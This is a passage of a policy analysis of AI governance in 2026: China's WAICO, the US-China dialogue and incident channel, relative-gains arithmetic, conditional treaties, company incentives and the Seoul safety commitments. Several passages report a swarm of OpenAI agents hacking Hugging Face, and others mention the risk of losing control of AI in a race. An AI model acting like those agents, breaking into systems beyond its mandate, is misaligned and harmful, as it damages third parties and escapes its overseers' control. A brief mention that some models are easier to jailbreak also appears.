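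| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
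| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 states have nearly half the world's land and people. The population share is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The group includes a large part of the developing world, but not Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, Bangladesh or India. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the conference drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, which means many governments attended without signing.

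The agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the organisation's stated aim as promoting cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists three priorities: building members' AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. The RCC, a telecommunications body of mostly post-Soviet states, adds common technical standards, systems that work together, and support for open-source AI in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

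Xi Jinping announced the main offers the next day. China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China would also set up AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and bring its "Mazu" weather-warning system to 30 countries.

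Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or about seven for each member of the G77. Seven well-trained officials a year would be valuable to a small country with no AI regulator, but would make much less difference to Indonesia or Brazil. The pledge also doesn't specify whether trainees would learn to test models or to sell them, and the effect on safety depends on which they learn.

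China had been giving this kind of help for some time. Basu describes an AI capacity-building group of 80 countries and UN bodies, which China and Zambia co-chair, and a centre for the BRICS countries that opened in Shanghai in January 2025. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with development and sovereignty. Blablová thinks WAICO may mostly group together projects that China already runs with individual countries.

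No Western power signed. The United States would have had trouble signing even if it liked the aims, because its AI Action Plan's main diplomatic goal is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. European governments have a different difficulty, which Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes in the CEIAS collection. He argues that WAICO will help normalize China's state-centred approach, in competition with the rights-based rules the European Union is trying to spread. He is alarmed that Serbia, a European state, signed on the first day.

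India is probably absent because of its rivalry with China, and the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are probably absent because of access to American chips. The absence of so many poorer states is harder to explain. Some may be waiting to see whether the organisation does anything, since a state can join later and Xi's offer of training is open to developing countries in general.

### Whether WAICO's members have any safety duties

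WAICO's agreement probably contains no binding safety duty. The foreign ministry's account, SESEC's summary and the RCC's list of functions all mention safe or trustworthy AI as an aim, but none mentions penalties or an obligation to test models, license companies, report incidents or admit inspectors. China had a strong reason to advertise such a duty, because it would have answered the criticism that WAICO is only a diplomatic club.

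*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by a Chinese institute, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, that gives WAICO a more ambitious role. In that analysis, WAICO coordinates rules for classifying model risks, runs joint responses to cross-border AI attacks, and manages a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure. Coordinating rules falls well short of requiring states to apply them. The official accounts don't mention the fund, and Blablová found in August that little was known about how WAICO would be funded.

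The institute also lists areas where it thinks China and the United States could still cooperate, starting with models that could help someone make biological weapons. So the side arguing for development is interested in safety too. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, resubmitted to a UN commission (China, 2025), gives development and security equal weight. WAICO makes specific promises on development but sets only general aims on security.

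WAICO has done little since July. On 17 July China's economic planning agency published an eight-point plan for AI cooperation. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) treats the plan as WAICO's to-do list, although the plan never names the organisation. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations for full operation were still under way.

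This is slow compared with another organisation that China recently founded. States signed in Hong Kong the convention establishing the International Organization for Mediation on 30 May 2025. According to CRI (2025), the convention took effect that August, and by October it had 37 signatories and eight ratifications and the organisation was operating. WAICO had almost as many signatories after nearly four months, but only its host had ratified. It may catch up, and treaties often take years, but for now most "founding members" have signed a text that their legislatures have not approved.

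### Whether aid would make anyone safer

The most obvious objection to a development bargain is that aid can get states to join an agreement without getting them to comply. This seems to have happened with WAICO. China offered training and technology, and 38 states signed, but apparently none of them took on a duty to regulate anything.

Supporters of development aid can reply that a donor should pay for results instead. A donor could fund an incident-reporting office in stages, releasing each payment once the office has handled real reports. The Multilateral Fund under the ozone treaty is the usual model for tying money to results. They can also say that much non-compliance happens because governments lack the ability to comply. Few of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had stable incident reporting. Threatening a government's trade won't give it the ability to examine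 a model.

That reply is convincing only for states that want to comply and can't, and an outsider will often struggle to tell them from states that could comply but prefer not to. But under payment by results, the weakest regulators will miss their targets and lose the money they need to improve. A sensible scheme would probably pay for basic staff without conditions and make the larger benefits, such as computing power, depend on performance.

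Sharing technology can also spread danger. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that García Herrero describes as approaching frontier quality at a fraction of Western prices. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes and would fit on 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or on 18 if compressed to half a byte per parameter. Working memory would require a few more chips. A university or a well-funded criminal group could rent this many, and the total is far below the 1,000-chip licensing threshold that Trager and his co-authors suggested.

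Blablová adds that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. An organisation that promotes open-source AI among states with weak regulators could therefore increase the danger that a safety agreement is meant to reduce.

But the risk varies greatly with what the donor shares. A weather-warning system is almost impossible to misuse on a large scale. Access to a model through an online service is riskier, but the provider can watch for abuse and close the account. A hospital or an attacker could use the same chips, and nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A development bargain could include much of the safer help without publishing any weights. Refusing to share Kimi K3 through a treaty would achieve nothing, because anyone can already download it. Blablová thinks WAICO could even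 reduce the danger if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models, which will continue to spread with or without it.

The remaining worry is that the sponsor gains influence without making anyone safer. Basu notes that companies such as Huawei already hold important positions in the AI infrastructure of several Asian, African and Latin American countries, which gives Beijing leverage over how those countries use it. Some of this equipment allegedly contains hidden access for spying. A Chinese model may also censor discussion of the right to protest wherever it is used. Caster argues that officials who take Chinese training courses may come to see Chinese practice as normal and promote it in other organisations, so WAICO could be influential without passing any rules.

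Developing countries can fairly answer that every sponsor wants influence. The United States openly wants the world to run on American technology, and Basu reports that it has withdrawn from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helped other countries build capacity. A government that refuses Chinese training may find that nobody else is offering any. Governments can limit their dependence by taking help from several donors, as many already do, or by pressing for a UN fund, where no single donor would choose the teachers.

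Influence and safety can also go together. A sponsor with power over its members could use it to raise standards, as the United States and Europe have often done through the bodies they lead. For WAICO, a good test will be whether its Council ever adopts a rule that burdens Chinese companies, such as requiring independent testing before they publish a model's weights. Members without frontier companies would have good reason to ask for such a rule, since their citizens would be among the model's users.

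## The case that rivalry between leading states comes first

A rule like that would burden Chinese companies but not their American competitors, so Beijing has good reason to resist it. Washington would have the same reason to resist a rule that fell mainly on OpenAI or Anthropic. People who put rivalry first think this problem determines which common rules are possible.

### Why a shared danger may not produce a shared rule

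The usual case for cooperation assumes that a state asks whether a deal leaves it better off. Realists, a school in international relations that sees states as competitors for power and security, think a state also asks who gains more. A state that worries about relative gains may refuse a deal that helps it if the deal helps its rival more, because the rival could later turn the difference against it. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, expressed this as a formula:

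U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its rival gains, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the rival's favour. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap.

Suppose the United States and China consider a testing rule that would give each of them a safety benefit of 6. American companies release more frontier models, so the burden of complying is 4 for the United States and only 1 for China. The United States would gain 2 overall and China 5. If k, the weight the United States gives to the gap between those gains, is 1, the deal is worth 2 − (5 − 2) = −1 to the United States. It turns the deal down and stays less safe because the burdens are uneven, even though both countries would benefit equally from avoiding the danger.

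If China took on extra duties that shifted 1.5 from its side to the American side, each country would gain 3.5 and the deal would be acceptable at any value of k. But the two governments would first have to agree on the numbers. For example, Washington could see a cap on training computation at today's highest level as the end of the American lead, since Chinese companies could keep growing until they reached the cap. Beijing could see the same cap as a way to stop China from ever getting ahead. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could keep it from catching up.

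The fear that a rival will gain more from a deal hinders cooperation most when only two states are competing. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this fear weakens as the number of comparable states grows, because a state that refuses every deal falls behind those that make them. Frontier AI has two leading states, and the same model can serve a company and an army, so the fear is probably strong.

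Even a deal with equal gains can fail if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Satellite images can show the size of a data centre and its power supply, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could learn more, but they might also see trade secrets.

Suspicion can therefore prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose mutual restraint would leave a country 4 points better off than an open race, while restraining itself alone would leave it 10 points worse off. If q is the chance that the rival complies, restraint is the better choice only when 4q is greater than 10(1 − q), which means q must be above 71%. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Formal models of AI races develop this logic further.

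In August 1963, during the Cold War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Training an AI model is closer to an underground test because it is hard to detect from a distance.

Some also fear that rules slow only those who obey them. A large American company would struggle to hide a forbidden training run from its own staff, the courts and the press, while a secret state-backed project might manage it. Copying adds to this fear. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. China called the accusation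 groundless. If it is true, imitators can skip the months of work an American company puts into making a model safe.

### The American case against global rules

The US government accepts that AI carries risks. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be very careful" with its bad elements, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and ruled out allowing anything that stifled AI.

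Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". He wanted sovereign nations to decide for themselves and to cooperate where they chose. Vice-President JD Vance had warned in Paris that February that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to use those bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

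The administration also treats American leadership in AI as safety policy. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a global rule that slowed American companies would make everyone less safe, even if China obeyed it.

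The complaint about bureaucracy is partly justified. The licensing threshold that Trager and his co-authors suggested in 2023 was far too low within three years, and a UN committee might have taken that long to agree on it. The claim that leadership protects people holds less consistently. A better American model can find weaknesses in software before an attacker does, and companies can then repair them. It does much less against somebody who uses a downloaded model to design a pathogen, and nothing about accidents that start in the leading country. Lim and Kok recount one such accident from July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

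None of these reasons rules out a narrow deal that Washington negotiates directly with Beijing, and the administration spent much of 2026 negotiating one.

### The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings describes it as a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

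Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the 2024 Geneva talks between the United States and China "modest". In Lima later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new talks began, calls that statement the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel ended with the change of government in Washington.

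Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle basic terms at most, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations.

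Four days later Trump said he expected no move towards guardrails and wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He added that China's position was the same.

The summit in Washington nevertheless produced two agreements on AI, which the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) China announced the channel and the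 November dialogue in its own statement, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These are the firmest results of the year because both governments confirmed them.

The White House said the two sides had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that on 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one side has described.

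At the same briefing, a journalist suggested to Guo that the new mechanism looked more American than Chinese. The journalist said China had wanted broad cooperation that included ethical standards and human control, while the United States preferred to cover only safety and warnings. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for global AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China seems to have accepted the narrow American format without giving up its wider aims, which it also pursues through the World AI Cooperation Organization.

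Neither government has explained how the channel would work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody knows which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent added a potentially important item on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

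### What happened in Shenzhen

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

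Washington had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a journalist asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to drawing ideological lines in AI and to forming closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

The two presidents then took different positions in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for humans to stay in control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But Xi also told the APEC leaders that AI was one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged them to use more of it, so it would be too simple to describe China as the side that puts safety first.

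What they agreed about civilian AI is much less certain. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, but that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo is a news aggregator, and no wire report or official text has confirmed the guardrails. BigGo also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain their tariff truce, while Reuters expected them to settle its fate in December. Even if Trump's words are accurate, guardrails neither side has defined don't yet require anyone to do anything.

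Bessent described a different result the next day. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made with AI, then said they had agreed that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is much narrower, and it leaves open who decides what counts as major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that only the American side has described the agreement in any detail, and that neither government has explained how it would work.

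The dialogue's promised November session is also unconfirmed. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and Trump said the leaders talked about super intelligence. But by early December neither government had announced a separate working session for officials to compare safety tests.

### Whether narrow deals can survive the rivalry

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel doesn't need strategic trust because it is based on vulnerabilities that both countries share. Xiao, deputy director of the centre where Sun works, argues that the countries should pursue practical cooperation while they compete. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agrees that the channel would be easy to set up, but he doubts that the two sides will use it well. He said that "in terms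 of actually dialling back competition, little will change."

The earlier arithmetic suggests that both sides of this argument could be right. A country could lose a great deal by limiting its own training when its rival does not, but it loses almost nothing by setting up a telephone line that its rival ignores. Deals with so little at risk can survive deep distrust. If an honest exchange is worth 4 and the rival's silence means a loss of 0.5, the channel is worth having whenever the chance of honesty is above 11%, compared with 71% for mutual restraint.

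The channel's usefulness would depend on the incident. If a swarm of American agents broke into a Chinese bank the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take the accident for an attack, and an early call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Beijing would have only Washington's word that it was an accident. The proof would be in the company's own records, and Lim and Kok note that the plan doesn't yet involve private companies.

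Direct lines between the United States and China have worked poorly in past crises. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, according to the Pentagon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, a refusal that better equipment would not have prevented.

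On the public record, the sceptical reading fits better. The 2026 agreements don't require any company to test, delay or disclose anything, while the chip rule has legal force. The summit did go ahead on the day the rule took effect, however, which is some evidence against that reading. China kept talking about safety without winning any relief on chips, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the growing number of working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship more durable, Fortune reports. But the Geneva channel also had its own officials, and it lasted for one meeting. The present dialogue depends heavily on Bessent and He, who mainly handle trade, so a new tariff dispute could easily interrupt it.

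The leaders' clearest statements on AI, in Lima and in Shenzhen, both concern weapons. Trager and his co-authors expected the opposite, and proposed starting with civilian AI because arms control is so hard. One explanation is that neither government wants a machine to start a war, and neither gives up a commercial advantage by promising to keep humans involved. A rule for civilian AI would immediately cost somebody money. The promises about weapons may also have been easier to make because they are almost impossible to check.

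Exchanging test methods would be a better sign of progress than another declaration. If American and Chinese evaluators used the same test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they would have the start of a minimum standard. Each side would take some risk, because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it.

### An alliance led by the United States

Some proposals accept the rivalry and start with a coalition on one side. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a club whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and use their control of the supply chain for advanced chips to stop non-members from undercutting them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a harder line the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that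 a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its aims.

These plans avoid the problem of relative gains between the United States and China by excluding China. Members would mostly be allies, who worry less about each other's gains. The plans also overlap with the case for development, since poorer states would get technology for joining. Their offer would resemble the one from Shanghai, with a different sponsor and probably more demanding conditions.

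However, China's companies would remain outside the rules, and Beijing would have a reason to speed up. The club's leverage may also shrink, because the pressure meant to bring China in also gives it a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, which would give the club some time.

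The nine-country agreement on supply chains could be the start of such a bloc. To become a safety club, it would also need common testing rules, which the American government would have to accept for its own companies first.

### A treaty that takes effect when the danger does

A conditional AI safety treaty would try to include both rivals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes strict oversight of AI development above a set amount of training computation. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable.

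The condition makes the treaty easier to accept, because companies could keep developing AI unless the institutes found the risk too high. Suppose a country would lose 10 units from a pause, and its government sees a 20% chance that the institutes will ever order one. The expected loss from signing is then 2 units. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated doesn't expect a pause, so it would see little to lose by signing.

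When the institutes do order a pause, the cost is 10 again. By then the most advanced models would also be at their most valuable, and the leading country would have the most to gain by disputing the institutes' finding or leaving the treaty. Each side would need to trust the institutes' judgement and be able to confirm that the other had stopped. The international network that the United States helped to launch in November 2024 did not include China, so the two countries would need a new body or a much larger network.

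The treaty therefore only postpones the problem of verification. Governments could use the time before any pause to agree on tests and build monitoring tools. A dialogue that actually compared test methods would be a natural place to start.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the view that a powerful country should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as possible, before its rivals do. AGI means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The paper questions whether racing to build it serves the leading states at all.

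They argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely, since developers in a hurry have less time for safety research and may lose control of what they build. Racing could also unsettle nuclear deterrence. A country that expects its rival's AI to make it permanently helpless may be tempted to act before that happens. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits people expect from winning, at much lower risk.

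Their point about catastrophe answers part of the argument from relative gains. If an uncontrolled AI would do 100 units of harm to each country, V and W are both −100 in Grieco's formula, so the gap is zero and k makes no difference. A lead has no value in a disaster that ruins both countries. The American complaint about distillation also supports their doubts about the prize. If Chinese companies can copy an American model soon after its release, racing produces only a short lead.

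But a rule would still burden some countries more than others, and a short lead could matter in a crisis. A government may also agree that a race is bad for everyone but keep racing because it expects its rival to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more persuasive about the choice between a race and an agreement that works than about what a country should do while no such agreement exists.

Whether a country accepts a safety rule depends heavily on how likely its officials think a shared catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each country. A rule that lowers its probability by 5 percentage points is worth 5 units to each, so a country would have to lose 5 units in other ways before rejecting it, leaving aside any worry about its rival's gains. If the reduction is only half a point, the rule is worth 0.5 units, and a modest commercial loss is enough reason to reject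 it. Trump's description of AI as "almost completely good" suggests that his estimate is closer to the lower figure.

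## What AI companies gain and lose from common rules

The heads of the largest American AI companies describe AI as much more dangerous than Trump does. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on AI within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Companies rarely ask governments to restrict their main product. These companies may fear it, or they may expect the restrictions to hurt others more.

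### Why a company might want common rules

A company that sells abroad saves money when countries agree on one set of requirements. Suppose 20 countries, including Kenya, each require their own safety test, at $1 million a test. A company that sells in all of them pays $20 million, so a single common test would save it money even at $10 million. But a company that sells only in Kenya would then pay $10 million instead of $1 million.

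Common rules also stop a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Two extra months of testing could therefore erase most of a company's lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by pressing on whatever the others do.

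AI companies can't easily coordinate by themselves, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may violate competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Common rules can also protect companies from the public backlash that one company's disaster would bring on all of them. A company can't reduce that risk much by being careful itself. Suppose each of five companies has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one company halves its own risk, the industry's risk only falls to 8.7%. If a common rule makes all five halve their risk, it falls to 4.9%.

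After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. The public already thinks poorly of the whole industry. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91% wanted safety guardrails.

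Fear of a backlash can also lead companies to propose mild rules, such as audits, before somebody else imposes harsh ones. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on other people's terms.

### What a company stands to lose

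The cost of delay depends on what the rule delays. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, a three-month wait for a licence could cost $1.5 billion in sales, far more than the tests. Under Amodei's less restrictive proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but could sell the stronger model in the meantime.

Outside checks also expose secrets. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as an employee, including to how a company trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company will probably grant this access more readily to an evaluator it knows than to an inspector who answers to several governments.

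A cap on training would hold back the leading companies first, as it would the leading countries. Any company may also suffer if its rivals write the rules. For example, if a standard required developers to monitor how customers use their models, OpenAI could comply, but a company that publishes its models' weights could not, however responsible it was.

### Which rules each kind of company would support

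Judging by how these companies make money, their preferences probably look like this:

| Company | Would support | Would resist |
|---|---|---|
| American frontier developer | Tests and audits for every frontier model; action against distillation | Sharing training methods; a cap that lets Chinese companies catch up |
| Chinese frontier developer | Common tests that foreign markets accept | Chip controls; foreign inspectors |
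| Publisher of open-weight models | Penalties for people who misuse a model | A licence before publication; liability for altered copies |
| Chip maker | Duties on those who build models | Export limits; tracking devices in chips |
| Cloud firm | Security standards that its data centres already meet | Inspecting customers' work; losing foreign customers |
| Small firm in a developing country | Tests that the original developer pays for and every market accepts | Import bans based on its government's failings; limits on free models |

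Nvidia's conduct fits the pattern. When Washington stopped sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter. It has also publicly opposed putting remote "kill switches" in chips. At the White House in September 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned", as Basu (2026) reported for Axios in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei, whose company buys chips, supports three bills to tighten control over them, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

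Microsoft proposed in May 2023 that governments license the data centres that run the most powerful models, and that cloud firms check who their customers are. Both requirements would cost Microsoft money, but they would cost a new competitor more because Microsoft already had large, well-guarded data centres and a compliance department.

Companies disagree most sharply over open-weight models. In July 2026, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign. In a reply quoted by Willison (2026), the company said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

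A rule against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment and cost the company almost nothing. If Chinese developers have copied American models, as Americans have alleged, the rule could also make Chinese open models worse or more expensive. Companies in Nairobi or Jakarta build products on those models because they are free. These companies and Anthropic therefore want opposite things from such a rule, even if they worry equally about AI-designed weapons.

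### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They came from countries including the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, setting out the level of severe risk it would not accept. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level, but the commitments included no penalty for companies that broke them.

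In March 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by the deadline, which it finalised in August. That month 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

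Companies also changed their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dropped protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard the model would have to meet.

OpenAI's clause is unusually frank about the problem that common rules are supposed to solve. A company that will hold back only while its competitors do can't offer the public much by itself. Anthropic's change is harder to excuse this way, because a company that sets its own standard can also lower it shortly before a test.

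The commitments influenced the law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and their test results. In those states, the largest companies are now legally required to do what eight signatories had promised but not done by March 2025.

### What Chinese developers have published

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) was among the 12 companies that METR counted. But 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024 through a national industry alliance. They promised to create safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about the models.

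DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its safety with a separate filter as considerably better. Anyone who downloads R1 can leave the filter out, so the lower rating is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

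Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference study of November 2026. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, and a way to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. The study is weak evidence that Chinese companies would accept such checks, because it disclaims representing any institution's position and lists no contributors from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

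Berkowitz writes that nobody in China is having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment" as the American executives. That seems right about public calls to slow down, but the lack of such calls doesn't show that Chinese developers think the danger is small. A Chinese executive has less freedom to campaign against national policy, and a company that is behind has less reason to want a slowdown.

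### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, according to SmarterX, is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

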